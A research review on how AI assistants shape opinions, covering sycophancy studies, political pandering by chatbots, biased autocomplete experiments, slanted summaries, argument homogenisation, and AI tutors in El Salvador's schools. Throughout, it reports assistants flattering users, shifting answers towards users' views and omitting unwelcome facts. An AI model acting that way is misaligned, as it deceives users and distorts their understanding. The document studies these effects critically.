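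The experiments didn't include a group that got a neutral reply or one that got no reply, so some of the difference may come from disapproval making people doubt themselves rather than from agreement making them surer. The experiments show that the kind of advice people get matters, but they can't show whether Marta and Jo would have been better off asking nobody.

### Political answers that shift towards the user

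Assistants adapt to users' political views as well as to their side of a quarrel. *AI Pandering* (2026) describes tests of ChatGPT and Grok in which language models played users with different political views. These simulated users discussed immigration, election integrity and vaccine safety, but never stated their ideology outright. In 60 to 90% of conversations, the chatbots moved towards the view the user had started with. They also recommended different news sources to different users, and expressed different levels of confidence in the same facts. The shift appeared quickly and was strongest with users who held extreme views.

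Researchers at the State University of Campinas in Brazil tested 21 models on political questions under three conditions: with no information about the user, with a left-wing user and with a right-wing user. Every model adjusted its answers to suit the user, as La Banca (2026) reports in *Artificial intelligence acts as an 'ideological chameleon' and may deepen political polarization*. The researchers ranked the models on a "chameleon index", on which Meta's Llama 3.1 8B shifted least and Google's Gemma 3 27B and OpenAI's GPT-5 Nano shifted most. Model size did not explain the ranking.

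Answers differed more on public safety and the economy than on corruption, justice and democratic institutions, perhaps because companies restrict what their models may say about the last three. The answers were not factually wrong but left out facts and opinions the user would not have welcomed. People could therefore ask the same assistant about crime, learn only true things and still have few facts in common.

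Both tests used simulated users, which limits what they can show. The Brazilian researchers told the models which side the user was on. People seldom say this when they ask about crime, though an assistant's memory might supply it. *AI Pandering* used a language model to play a committed partisan, and the model may press its views more steadily than a person would. It may also be agreeable itself, in which case it may converge with the assistant more readily than a person would. A supplement to the paper partly addresses this objection by looking for a similar pattern in WildChat, a collection of real conversations. But neither test can show whether anyone's beliefs changed.

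The results might seem to contradict Burn-Murdoch's finding that chatbots pull hardliners towards the centre, but a chatbot that moves only part of the way towards each user still narrows the spread of opinion. Suppose that a model's usual position is *c*, the user's is *u*, and the model shifts a fraction *s* of the way towards the user:

answer = *c* + *s*(*u* − *c*)

If each user then moves a fraction *w* of the way towards the answer, the variance of users' opinions is multiplied by (1 − *w*(1 − *s*))². With *w* at 0.2, as in Burn-Murdoch's simulation, the outcomes are:

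| How far the model shifts towards the user | *s* | Variance afterwards, as a share of the original |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 0 | 64% |
| Halfway | 0.5 | 81% |
| All the way | 1 | 100% |
| Beyond the user's own view | 1.5 | 121% |

An assistant drives people apart only if it goes beyond the views they already hold. The assistant in the cottage example gave each woman a stronger claim than she had started with.

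### When sycophantic advice narrows the gap

An experiment that did include people who got no advice suggests that assistants do not usually go that far. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) had 1,500 people each make ten decisions from a set of 30, such as how to invest money, how much to share with someone else and whether to support a public policy. Participants said which way they were leaning, then either decided on their own or talked to a chatbot, which was either an ordinary one or one instructed to be more sycophantic.

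The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic. It was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument that supported the person's leaning than one that opposed it. Yet people who had leaned in opposite directions ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together than they did without a chat. The more sycophantic version was 59 points more likely to raise a supporting argument than an opposing one. It brought people together less, but did not drive them significantly further apart than having no chat. Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed 249 researchers, and 82.3% predicted that AI advice would push people apart.

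The most likely explanation is that people learned something. On tasks with a correct answer, the ordinary chatbot improved accuracy by 0.12 standard deviations, and choices converged more when it gave more facts and a larger share of opposing arguments. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that people expect some flattery and allow for it, so only unexpected flattery misleads them. This fits their finding that people who used AI at least weekly converged more than those who used it less. But regular users could also differ in other ways, such as asking better questions.

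The *Science* study compared agreement with disapproval. Participants trusted the agreeable assistant more and said they were 13% more likely to use it again. Conlon and Schwardmann compared the usual amount of flattery with a larger amount, and found that the extra sycophancy made a chatbot seem less useful and less enjoyable. The results may differ because people like an assistant to agree with them but find it tiresome when it overdoes it. If so, companies have little commercial reason to make assistants much more sycophantic than they are, or to make them stern.

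The convergence may not extend to personal quarrels. Everyone in the experiment read the same description of each decision, so nobody could leave out a detail like the hospital or the cousin. In a quarrel, the assistant gets its facts only from someone who wants to be right. An assistant could therefore make people's views on how to invest their savings more alike and still make an argument between friends worse.

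### Reddit after ChatGPT's launch

Wang, Anbudurai and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse*, looked for effects outside the laboratory. They studied 6.9 million posts and comments by 334,002 people on Reddit's largest political forum. ChatGPT launched on 30 November 2022. The researchers measured how comments changed between the three months before that date and the three months after, then subtracted the change over the same months a year earlier:

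estimated effect = (after − before in 2022–23) − (after − before in 2021–22)

This removes anything that happens every winter, but not what happened only in 2022. American midterm elections took place three weeks before the launch.

To measure political slant, the researchers compared the words in each comment with those that Democrats and Republicans used in Congress in 2021. Republicans, for example, spoke more of "illegal immigrants" and Democrats more of "gun violence". On a scale from −1 to 1, comments by liberal-leaning writers became about 0.003 more liberal, and those by conservative-leaning writers about 0.003 more conservative. Because most comments score close to zero, the researchers calculate that even this tiny shift would move a typical partisan comment into the most extreme 30% on its side. Hostile and toxic language also fell slightly.

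Sycophancy could explain the change in slant. Replies that looked AI-assisted moved towards the view of the post they answered. This reinforced shared views when people replied to their own side and moderated disagreement when they replied to opponents, but the reinforcing effect was larger. The increase in polarisation was also concentrated among infrequent posters, whose comments changed most in ways typical of AI text, becoming longer and more predictable. The researchers found no similar polarisation when they repeated the analysis with false launch dates, including one three weeks early to test for an effect of the elections.

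However, there is good reason to doubt the finding about AI-assisted replies. The researchers could not observe who used ChatGPT, so they ran the comments through a detector and labelled the 30% with the lowest "human" scores as AI-assisted. The detector gave the average comment only a 28.6% probability of being human, although nine of the twelve months in the study came before ChatGPT existed. The results held with other cut-offs, but changing the cut-off cannot correct for a detector that mistakes so much human writing for AI. The measure of slant is also a problem because it counts phrases without regard to what the writer says about them, so a liberal who repeats a conservative's phrase to dispute it would seem to have moved to the right.

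The fall in affective polarisation is even less certain. Toxicity fell by about 0.002 on a scale from 0 to 1, and this may have been because an election campaign had ended. Even if ChatGPT was responsible, people can write more politely without liking their opponents any more. Conservatives' hostility fell by 0.0058 in replies to other conservatives and by 0.0055 in replies to liberals, so the gap between how they treated allies and opponents did not narrow.

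Wang and colleagues warn that they measured what people wrote rather than what they believed, and that they covered only the first three months. Those early users' assistants did not remember months of their conversations. The study is suggestive evidence that AI help can make political writing more partisan and slightly more polite, but weak evidence about how today's assistants affect people's opinions.

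### One model for everyone, or one for each person

Even if adapting to users can split a common account of the facts, stopping models from adapting creates another problem, Gârbacea (2026) argues in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*. Companies usually train a model on the combined preferences of many people. If 60% of them like direct answers and 40% like careful qualifications, the resulting model will be direct with everybody. The same averaging can impose one culture's assumptions on everyone else. For example, models tend to describe a Western wedding when asked what a wedding looks like.

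Gârbacea argues that models should learn each person's preferences instead. She accepts that this could trap people in their existing views or make them easier to manipulate, and proposes limits on personalisation that would keep safety rules the same for everyone. Those rules might not ensure that everyone gets the same facts. The Brazilian models gave left-wing and right-wing users different selections of true information, which need not break any safety rule.

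The trade-off is easier to manage if style and content can vary separately. A nurse and a patient can get the same facts about a drug in different words. Content is harder to hold constant, because people often ask about their own circumstances. A farmer and a bus passenger who ask about a fuel tax both reasonably want to know what it would cost them. If the farmer hears only about diesel and the passenger only about cheaper fares, each may find the other's opinion baffling. An assistant could give both the same short account of who would gain and lose before turning to their own case. That would take each of them more time, and somebody would still have to decide what the shared account should include.

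Grisold and Schneider (2026), in *GenAI as an 'Invisible Hand' in Opinion Dynamics*, simulated how these choices might affect groups. They ran 50,000 discussions of 50 controversial statements, such as whether parents should have the right to genetically modify their unborn children. Language models played the people, who exchanged views over several rounds and in most versions also consulted an assistant. The researchers told the assistant to agree, disagree or stay neutral, and gave it the person's profile, their latest answer or no information about them. They compared the group's average opinion, on a five-point scale, with that of the same group without an assistant.

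An assistant that took sides had more influence when it was given the person's profile. In mixed groups, one that disagreed shifted the average by 0.123 points without a profile and 0.211 with one. Disagreement moved groups more than agreement did, partly because someone already at the end of the scale can't move past it. A neutral assistant shifted the average by 0.123 points in like-minded groups and 0.069 in mixed ones. Grisold and Schneider think it gave the like-minded groups a view they lacked, which kept them from talking themselves into more extreme positions.

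The shifts are small, and the measure ignores their direction, so random variation between runs would also count as influence. Language models may also be more or less easily persuaded by a well-made argument than people are. Grisold and Schneider present their results as hypotheses to test on people. The hypothesis about neutral assistants is worth testing soon, since a company could change that setting for all its users at once.

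### Sycophancy in newer models

Sycophancy remains common in models released in the second half of 2026. *FIGS* (2026) reports tests of eight recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 and Grok 4.6, in longer conversations. The models were often sycophantic and seldom cold when given ordinary instructions.

Whether it is getting better or worse depends on the test:

- Conlon and Schwardmann sent the same 60 opening messages to 102 models from 17 companies and found no upward trend.
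- *The Granularity Gap* (2026) gives Google's Gemini models an average sycophancy score of 1.43 for generation 2.0, 1.83 for generation 2.5 and 1.48 for generation 3.0, so a rise was followed by a return to the earlier level.
- Stanford researchers checked which known weaknesses of language models had faded over the years, according to a Russian news report by Губайловский, *ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше*. The newest models had almost stopped inventing references, but the tendency to agree with users had grown.

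These findings may conflict less than they seem to. Conlon and Schwardmann looked only at first replies, and sycophancy tends to increase as a conversation goes on, according to the researcher Dana Calacci in Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships*. A model could give better first answers than its predecessor and still defer to the user more readily later on. None of the three comparisons shows sycophancy declining steadily, as invented references have.

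Reducing sycophancy is possible but has side effects. Cheng's team found that even telling a model to begin its reply with "wait a minute" made it more critical. In the *FIGS* tests, an instruction to put accuracy first reduced sycophancy in all eight models, but also made them colder towards users who needed sympathy. Coldness could matter in political conversations too, since people in Hruschka and Appel's trial liked their opponents less after talking to a blunt assistant than to a considerate one.

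A model that is less likely to give way to its users may also be less likely to accept good evidence. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) reports how often six models changed their answer to a factual question when either the user or a trustworthy source, such as a textbook, contradicted it. Instructions that made the models less likely to give way to the user also made them less likely to accept the source's answer, and the two effects were closely correlated. Such instructions could therefore also lead an assistant to reject corrections from fact-checkers, and Grok's accuracy on X depended on accepting those.

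## Writing help and summaries that change opinions

People who ask an assistant to judge a quarrel or discuss immigration know that its reply may contain an opinion. People are less likely to expect one when an assistant suggests how to finish their sentence or summarizes a strike from a century ago. These suggestions and summaries can still change what people think, and they reach people who would never discuss politics with an assistant.

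### Suggestions that take a side

Research on whether writing assistants change opinions began with an experiment by Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023). They asked 1,506 people to reply to a post on a mock Reddit page about whether social media is good for society. A control group wrote alone. Two other groups had a writing assistant based on GPT-3, an OpenAI model older than ChatGPT. The assistant suggested a continuation whenever a participant paused for three-quarters of a second, and the participant could accept it word by word, ignore it or ask for another. Hidden instructions made the assistant argue that social media was good for society when it helped one group, and that it was bad when it helped the other.

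According to Waldron's *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (2023), people who had an AI writing assistant were twice as likely as the control group to write a paragraph that agreed with it. In a survey straight afterwards, they were also significantly more likely to say they shared its opinion. Jakesch and colleagues call this "latent persuasion". The assistant makes some views easier to express than others, rather than delivering a message to an audience as a propagandist does. It could do so without anyone at the company that makes it knowing.

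In early tests, the assistant switched to the writer's side whenever the writer argued strongly for the opposite view, so the researchers added a second hidden instruction just before the writer's latest sentence to keep it biased. Ordinary autocomplete has no such instruction and would presumably follow the writer more often. The experiment is therefore better evidence of what a company could do with autocomplete than of what autocomplete normally does. The researchers also chose a subject on which few people have entrenched views.

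In March 2026, a Cornell group led by Sterling Williams-Ceci and Mor Naaman published a larger set of experiments in *Science Advances*, with about 2,500 participants and more divisive subjects. These included standardised testing in schools, the death penalty and voting rights for felons, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. The researchers again deliberately biased the suggestions. According to Particle.news' *Biased AI Autocomplete Can Shift Opinions, Peer-Reviewed Study Finds*, people who saw the biased suggestions moved about half a point towards the assistant's view on a scale from 1 to 5, or about an eighth of the scale's range.

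Scientific American reports that most participants didn't think the suggestions were biased or notice that their own views had changed. The researchers warned some participants about the bias before they wrote and others afterwards, but Naaman said "nothing helped". A warning also didn't stop people from changing their minds in the conspiracy experiments by Costello and colleagues, so labelling an assistant as possibly biased will probably do little to limit its influence.

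One explanation is that people who accept biased suggestions are stating the biased view themselves, which psychologists have found can change a person's attitudes. This would explain why the group also found, as Digital Watch's *Biased AI suggestions shift societal attitudes* reports, that the suggestions moved people more than a ready-made set of arguments did. But according to Particle.news, opinions also shifted among people who didn't accept the suggested text. Perhaps seeing a suggestion while deciding what to say gives people an argument they would not have thought of, even if they ignore the wording.

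Science News warns that a biased model with enough users could sway a whole population's position on a policy. That would change the average opinion, but people would agree more only if those furthest from the assistant's view moved the most. Digital Watch reports that the suggestions influenced people of all political leanings, but that doesn't show who moved the most.

Assistants that favor opposing views could also drive people apart. Jakesch and colleagues assigned people to the two assistants at random, so the groups would have started with similar opinions, but they finished with different ones. If two groups started with the same average opinion and moved half a point in opposite directions, they would end up a full point apart.

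### Summaries with nothing false in them

An assistant can also change opinions when nobody has told it to take a side. In *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions*, Shu, Karell and colleagues (2026) had 1,912 Americans read short summaries of two events. One was the Seattle General Strike of February 1919, when 65,000 workers stopped work. The other was a series of student protests in 1968 that led universities to set up ethnic studies departments. Some participants read summaries from Wikipedia, and others read summaries by GPT-4o, which the researchers had asked to write as a historian and teacher, as a liberal or as a conservative. All the AI summaries were factually accurate.

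Participants then answered questions on related issues, such as when strikes are appropriate and whether schools should use the curriculum to advance social justice. The researchers scored the answers from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal).

| Summary | Average opinion | Difference from Wikipedia, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 3.47 | – |
| GPT-4o, no political instruction | 3.57 | 0.14 |
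| GPT-4o, liberal framing | 3.67 | 0.28 |
| GPT-4o, conservative framing | 3.36 | −0.13 |

An invented example shows how an accurate summary can do this. Suppose that the bus drivers of a small town once went on strike for a week, and that all of the following is true:

- The drivers had gone four years without a rise.
- The company's profits had doubled in that time.
- The strikers kept the hospital route running.
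- Market traders lost a week's takings.
- Two strikers smashed the windows of a bus.
- The union had turned down a 3% rise.

Most readers would sympathize with the drivers after reading a summary of the first three facts, but not after reading a summary of the last three, even though both would pass a fact-check. Wording can add to the effect, since "walked out" sounds more abrupt than "stopped work". A reader who has never heard of the strike can't tell what is missing, and would do well in a test on whichever summary they had read. Any short summary leaves something out, so an assistant can't avoid these choices.

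This helps explain why the researchers picked obscure events. Karell, a co-author, told Dolan in *Relying on AI chatbots for historical facts can influence your political beliefs* (2026) that summaries of the September 11 attacks or the Capitol riot would probably have had no effect, because many people already have firm views about them. If he is right, summaries influence people most on the subjects they know least about, which are also the ones they are most likely to look up.

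The liberal summaries moved liberals, moderates and conservatives by similar amounts (0.18 to 0.21 points), so the groups stayed about as far apart as before. The conservative summaries had a clear effect only on conservatives, who moved 0.17 points further right. Liberals hardly moved, so the gap between them and conservatives grew.

The result for the ordinary GPT-4o summaries matters most for everyday use but is the least certain. The shift was only a tenth of a point, and it was not statistically significant among liberals, moderates or conservatives separately. Everyone read a summary before answering the questions, so the study shows that GPT-4o left people more liberal than Wikipedia did, but not which was closer to a neutral account. Further checks suggested that GPT-4o tends to frame many similar events in a liberal way. Karell calls the effects modest and says they might accumulate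 over many uses, but nobody has tested this yet.

On scales of the same length, the deliberately biased autocomplete shifted people's opinions about five times as far as these ordinary summaries. The subjects and comparison groups differed, so the ratio is only rough. But it suggests that a company trying to influence its users could shift their opinions much more than a model's accidental slant does now.

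### Fewer arguments

An assistant may change the reasons people give even when their opinions stay the same. *Argument Collapse* (Kim, Chang and colleagues, 2026) compared essays by people and by AI models on the same questions. The human essays were 1,039 short pieces from 195 debates in *The New York Times* and 448 longer ones from 61 *Boston Review* forums, and the models were five from the GPT, Claude, Gemini, DeepSeek and Minimax families. An argument counted as unique if it did not substantially overlap with any other in a sample from the same debate and the same kind of writer.

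The samples had to be the same size, because an argument is more likely to have a match in a larger group. If *n* essays answer a question and *d* of the others make the same argument as a given essay, then in a random sample of *m* essays that includes it:

chance that the argument counts as unique = C(*n* − 1 − *d*, *m* − 1) ÷ C(*n* − 1, *m* − 1)

Here C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* things from *a*. Suppose nine people write essays, and one writer's argument also appears in one of the other eight essays. In a random sample of five essays that includes the writer's, the argument has a 35 in 70 chance, or 50%, of counting as unique. Averaging these chances over every essay in a group gives the figures below.

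| Share of arguments that were unique | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Main arguments, *New York Times* | 65.3% | 3.4% |
| Main arguments, *Boston Review* | 78.6% | 18.4% |
| Supporting reasons for the same main argument, *New York Times* | 41.0% | 9.1% |
| Supporting reasons for the same main argument, *Boston Review* | 42.2% | 16.3% |

One debate was about whether Americans are too obsessed with cleanliness. All five models replied that people should keep up basic hygiene but give up the neurotic pursuit of sterility. Two of the nine human writers said much the same. Others wrote about religious purification, about cultures that define cleanliness differently, or about the futility of trying to control a messy life.

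The models also gave vaguer supporting reasons, such as unspecified research or the general idea that a company's security failures harm the public. People more often named a particular case, such as Hurricane Sandy, or a particular remedy, such as bicycle lanes separated from traffic by a physical barrier.

These models wrote whole essays by themselves, but one version of the test was closer to how people get help. The researchers gave each model a human writer's main argument, background and tone, and asked for an essay from that person's perspective. When a model wrote for different people who shared a main argument, 18.4% of its supporting reasons were unique, compared with 41.0% of the people's own. As with the class essays on school uniforms, an assistant can argue for each person's position and still reduce the variety of reasons in the debate.

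Models give more varied arguments when asked to. When the researchers told each model to make a set of essays as different as possible, between 45% (GPT) and 82% (Gemini) of the main arguments were unique. However, a typical model still found only about half of the arguments that people had made, and many of its new arguments were ones that nobody in the debate had raised. The five models together found nearly all the arguments that several people had made, but only about two-thirds of those that only one person had made.

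The comparison probably exaggerates the difference between assistants and the general public. Both publications invited their contributors, and an editor who commissions several replies to one question has good reason to choose people who will say different things. Randomly chosen members of the public might repeat one another much more. The study also did not measure quality or accuracy, and an unusual argument can be a bad one. When a question has a settled answer, such as whether to wash your hands, it does no harm if five models agree.

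Automatic graders may partly explain why models repeat common arguments. The researchers tried six, including two trained on people's preferences between answers, like the models companies use in post-training. All six tended to prefer essays with common arguments to essays with unique ones, although in one case the preference among human essays could have been due to chance. If companies train assistants with graders like these, the training may teach the assistants to avoid unusual arguments, much as training on people's approval can teach them to agree with people.

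### Essays that stay neutral

Some people who use an assistant may end up with no position. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) asked 100 Americans to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness. They let 55 of them, chosen at random, use GPT-4o mini as they liked, and the other 45 wrote without AI. About half of the 55 relied on it heavily, and the share of neutral essays among these heavy users was 68.9% higher than among people without AI. This increase is relative, so if 30% of the essays written without AI were neutral, the figure for heavy users would be about 51%.

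The researchers randomised access to the assistant but not how much people used it. Someone without a firm view on money and happiness may be more willing to let a model write the essay, and might have written a neutral one anyway. People who used the assistant only for information or advice wrote essays much like those of the control group. It would be fairer to compare everyone who had access with everyone who did not, because those two groups were assigned at random.

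It is also unclear whether a neutral essay reflects a balanced view or leaves out what the writer believes. "It depends" may be the best answer to a question this broad, and a writer who reached it after considering both sides would have gained something. But another writer might still believe that money brings happiness and submit an essay that doesn't say so. To tell these cases apart, the researchers would have needed to ask people privately what they thought before and after writing.

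Heavy users rated their essays as much less in their own voice, and somewhat less creative, than the control group rated theirs, though the two groups were about equally satisfied with the result. This suggests a loss of the writers' own views, because people who had thought their way to a balanced view would be more likely to recognise it as their own.

Models don't write neutrally on every subject. In *Argument Collapse*, 9.4% of the models' essays on yes-or-no questions were neutral, compared with 7.2% of the human ones. The models usually took a side but less firmly, with a strong position in 63.4% of essays compared with 76.1% for people. Abdulhai and colleagues also found models making essays more one-sided. They took 86 essays about self-driving cars that students had written in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Three models then revised the essays using feedback that a human expert had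 given at the time. The students' revisions had been small and went in many directions. The models made larger changes, which moved the essays in a common direction and often towards support for self-driving cars.

This happened even when the researchers asked only for grammar corrections. One student had written that America was perhaps not ready for self-driving cars because the advantages did not outweigh the drawbacks. Claude Haiku kept the conclusion but reversed the reason, writing that the drawbacks did not outweigh the benefits. A student who didn't reread that sentence carefully would have handed in an argument that made no sense.

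Help with writing may also affect real decisions. Abdulhai and colleagues examined reviews of papers submitted to the International Conference on Learning Representations, a leading machine-learning conference. AI-detection software had classed 21% of the reviews as AI-generated, although the conference prohibited this. The researchers compared the two kinds of review on about 9,000 papers that had one by a person and one by AI. The AI reviews gave scores that were a point higher on average. They also put less emphasis on whether a paper was clear or important, and more on whether others could reproduce the results. Detectors make mistakes, and reviewers who hand their work to a model may be more lenient anyway. If the difference is real, though, these reviewers' use of AI has changed the standards by which a scientific field judges its papers.

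### Similar prose and similar beliefs

In their review *The homogenizing effect of large language models on human expression and thought* (*Trends in Cognitive Sciences*), Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani (2026) make the much broader claim that models are making people's language, perspectives and reasoning more alike. Models favour common patterns in their training text, people adopt those patterns, and later models learn from what people then write. The researchers accept that some standardisation is useful, for example when it makes coordination easier or reduces prejudice against people who write in a dialect. But they warn that a society whose members think alike will be worse at solving problems.

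A study by some of the same researchers can be used to test this claim. *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues, 2025; published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in August 2026) analysed more than 880,000 texts. The researchers scored the complexity of each text's writing and tracked how much the scores varied from month to month. After ChatGPT's launch, variation declined in Reddit stories, local news articles and summaries of computer science papers, though it had already been falling in the summaries. Greater use of AI predicted later falls in variation on Reddit and in the summaries, but not clearly in the news articles.

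The researchers also had GPT-3.5, Llama 3 and Gemini Pro rewrite texts people had written before ChatGPT existed. Rewriting usually reduced the variation in complexity, with significant falls of 21% to 50%, but the variation rose when Llama corrected the grammar of scientific summaries. The meaning changed much less. 87% of the rewritten texts scored above 0.95 for similarity in meaning to their originals, where 1 is the maximum.

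This seems to contradict Abdulhai and colleagues, who found that even light editing altered the meaning. Both findings can be right because the two teams measured different things. A similarity score compares whole texts, so it can stay high when an edit reverses one crucial clause, as in the sentence about self-driving cars. Abdulhai and colleagues looked for a common direction in the changes, which can exist even if each change is small. The teams also used different models and tasks. The safest reading is that rewriting keeps most of what a text says but can't be relied on to keep its main point.

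Similar prose is weak evidence of similar belief, because assistants would make people's prose more alike even if they never changed anyone's mind. In the town arguing about its high street, suppose the shopkeeper and a neighbour who wants to ban cars both ask an assistant to polish their letters to the council. The letters come back with the same calm tone and tidy paragraphs, but the two women disagree as much as before.

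The review cites the co-writing experiment by Jakesch and colleagues as evidence that perspectives are narrowing as well. That experiment did measure opinions, but it used two assistants with opposite views, and the people who used them ended up further apart. It is good evidence that an assistant can influence what people think, but it would support the review's claim only if most people used assistants that leaned the same way on the same subject.

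The review has better evidence about ideas. In experiments on creative work, people who used ChatGPT produced more ideas, in more detail, but their ideas were also more like one another's. Much of the review's evidence on reasoning concerns how models reason rather than how people do. Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani acknowledge that no studies have followed people long enough to show whether relying on these models permanently changes their thinking.

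AI rewriting can make people's politics look more alike than they are. Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues trained computer programs to guess an author's party from a text, then tested them on versions that a model had rewritten. The programs became less accurate and more often labelled Republicans as Democrats, although the texts still said much the same things. Researchers who infer political opinions from wording, as Wang and colleagues did with Reddit comments, could therefore mistake the effects of AI rewriting for a change in people's beliefs.

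## AI tutors and chatbots in schools and universities

Pupils usually have to use the tutor their school provides, while adults who dislike an assistant's suggestions can ignore them or switch to another product. Pupils also know less than adults about most subjects, which makes them easier to influence if Karell is right that summaries sway people most on unfamiliar topics. Because the school endorses the tutor, pupils tend to believe what it says without checking. They may use it for most of their schooling, whereas the political conversations in most trials lasted minutes. If a government buys one tutor for a whole country, any error or slant in it could reach every pupil.

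Schools exist partly to make people's beliefs more alike. All pupils should learn that seven times eight is 56, for example. Convergence is more of a worry in history, literature and politics. A tutor explaining El Salvador's civil war (1980–1992) has to choose which facts to include, and the choice may affect whom pupils blame. So a tutor's effect on disagreement depends a good deal on which subjects it teaches.

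### El Salvador's two programmes

On 11 December 2025, xAI (2025) announced that it would bring Grok to more than 5,000 public schools in El Salvador over two years, reaching over a million pupils. The company promised tutoring that follows the curriculum and adapts to each pupil's pace, and said it would develop the system with the government. President Nayib Bukele called his country "a testbed for innovation".

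The government was already running a separate tutoring pilot, which began in ten schools in 2024 and grew to 171 (Estrategia & Negocios, *El Salvador lleva la IA a 1.000 escuelas para transformar el aprendizaje*, 2026). The tutor works alongside ordinary lessons, setting exercises, answering questions, repeating explanations and adjusting tasks to the pupil's level (Minero, *Nayib Bukele asegura que escuelas con tutores de IA alcanzaron el nivel*, 2026). By September 2026 the programme had spread to about 1,000 schools, and Bukele promised to extend it to every public school within 18 months. The World Bank supports this expansion, which aims to reach about 500,000 pupils, roughly half the number in xAI's announcement.

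### The comparison with Germany and Sweden

In June 2026, 1,198 pupils at the pilot schools took PISA for Schools, a version of the international PISA test of 15-year-olds that lets individual schools compare themselves with other countries. Bukele announced that the pupils' results in reading, mathematics and science were comparable with the 2022 German and Swedish averages.

Those averages ranged from 475 to 494 points, depending on the subject. El Salvador's national scores in PISA 2025 ranged from 346 to 385, according to El Salvador in English's *El Salvador's Ministry of Education Presents PISA 2025 Results* (2026). The pilot pupils must therefore have scored roughly 100 points above the national average, or about one standard deviation on PISA's original scale. A little over a year of tutoring alone is very unlikely to have produced so large a difference.

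Some of the pilot schools' advantage probably existed before the pilot began. *Bukele sale al paso de críticas y defiende la reforma educativa* (Carranza, 2026) reports that Bukele said the 171 schools were not a representative sample. The government had picked schools with adequate buildings, internet connections and communities willing to take part, and these may well have already had better results. The test also covered an average of only about seven pupils per school, so it matters how the organisers chose them. To measure how much the pupils had improved, researchers would need the pupils' earlier scores or the scores of similar schools without the programme, and a comparison with Germany provides neither.

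Besides the software, schools in the pilot also received equipment, teacher training and other support, and teacher attendance rose from 76% to 97%, according to El Salvador in English's *El Salvador's AI Education Pilot Coincides With Teacher Attendance Rising* (2026). If those figures are right, teachers were present about 28% more often. The platform required them to log in and out, which may have encouraged them to turn up and may also have changed how schools recorded attendance. If teachers did come more often, the login requirement could have helped pupils even if the tutoring had no effect.

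Bukele accepts that the gains can't be credited to the tutors alone, though there is some reason to think such software can help. *Improving Student Outcomes through Adaptive Learning Platforms* (Lopez and Pineda, 2026) describes an experiment in the Dominican Republic in which teachers could improve learning by using programs that adapt to each pupil. But classes that also had tutoring used the software less, and combining the two did not necessarily produce a larger benefit. So we can't work out the effect of El Salvador's tutors by subtracting a guess for each of the other changes.

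### Which model, which subjects and who checks

It is unclear which model taught the pilot pupils. El Salvador is developing its AI tools with Grok and two other products or companies, Kira Learning and I Hate Flying Bugs, according to *How El Salvador Is Using AI Tutors to Transform Public Education* (El Salvador in English, 2026), a report favourable to the government. The pilot began more than a year before the xAI agreement. In late August 2026, Bukele replied to a post by Musk with a promise of "fantastic news" about Grok in schools (Martínez, 2026, *Bukele anticipa "noticias fantásticas" sobre Grok en escuelas*). He publicised the test results days later, so people could easily have credited Grok for another company's tutor.

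In March 2026, the World Bank approved a new programme called AprendES (World Bank, 2026). It covers grades 2 to 11, and its classroom work concentrates on reading and mathematics, according to Dinero's *Assembly approves over US$501 million to modernize education system with technology*. There is little room for political slant in mathematics but more in reading, because someone has to choose the texts. xAI set no limit on subjects when it announced its own project.

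The education ministry runs the World Bank programme, so it has the most obvious control over what the tutors teach. The Bank is lending $501 million and ties payments to progress in learning, effective use of technology and stronger institutions. None of these conditions is an audit of the tutors' answers. People who think the project has harmed them can complain to the Bank's Inspection Panel, according to Early Warning System's *Accelerate Learning in El Salvador with Digital Innovation*. But the panel investigates whether the Bank followed its own policies, so a parent could use it only indirectly to challenge a tutor's account of the civil war. It is unclear whether anyone independent of the ministry and its suppliers checks what the tutors tell pupils.

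Both the state and xAI could change those answers. In late 2025 the ministry planned to replace all its study programmes, but teachers in San Salvador did not yet know which topics it would add or drop, according to El Salvador Now's *Educators, unions await details on curriculum overhaul* (2025). A tutor that follows the curriculum would pass any changes on to pupils. xAI can also change Grok's answers, and has done so before. Earlier in 2025 it had to remove posts in which Grok appeared to praise Adolf Hitler, as Newsday noted when it reported the agreement.

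Governments can slant textbooks, but a parent can read the same page as their child, and a historian can compare this year's edition with last year's. An AI tutor may explain the same war differently to two pupils in the same class, and those explanations might not appear anywhere else. Checking a tutor for slant would require records of real conversations or regular tests with the same questions.

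Pupils will also find it harder to check the tutor if their teachers prepare lessons on the same platform, because the teachers may repeat its errors. Asking a teacher is an independent check only if the teacher knows the subject or has consulted another source.

### Agreements in other countries

Other governments and school systems are making similar agreements, although many give the assistant to teachers first. *As Schools Embrace A.I. Tools, Skeptics Raise Concerns* (Singer, 2026) describes an agreement in Kazakhstan to give 165,000 educators a version of ChatGPT made for schools and universities. In the United Arab Emirates, Microsoft agreed to supply AI tools and training to more than 200,000 students and educators. Iceland is letting several hundred teachers try Gemini or Claude while keeping pupils out of the trial. If a teacher uses an assistant to plan lessons, its choices can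 still reach the class, but a trained teacher has had a chance to correct them.

In Estonia, more than 90% of high-school students were already using chatbots for schoolwork before the government introduced its own programme. Researchers at the University of Tartu worked with OpenAI to make the schools' version of ChatGPT reply with questions instead of direct answers. Without this version, most of these students would use an ordinary chatbot at home rather than a book or a teacher. The schools' version could therefore encourage them to think more than they otherwise would, even if it encouraged less thinking than a good lesson would.

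In Peru, about 4,500 pupils in their last year at 85 public secondary schools in Lima have used a more limited AI mathematics tutor, combined with a career coach, since March 2026, according to the World Bank's *Artificial Intelligence in Action in Latin America's Schools* (2026). The coach could do more than the tutor to make pupils alike. Teaching thousands of them the same method for solving an equation is harmless, but steering them all towards the same few jobs could be harmful.

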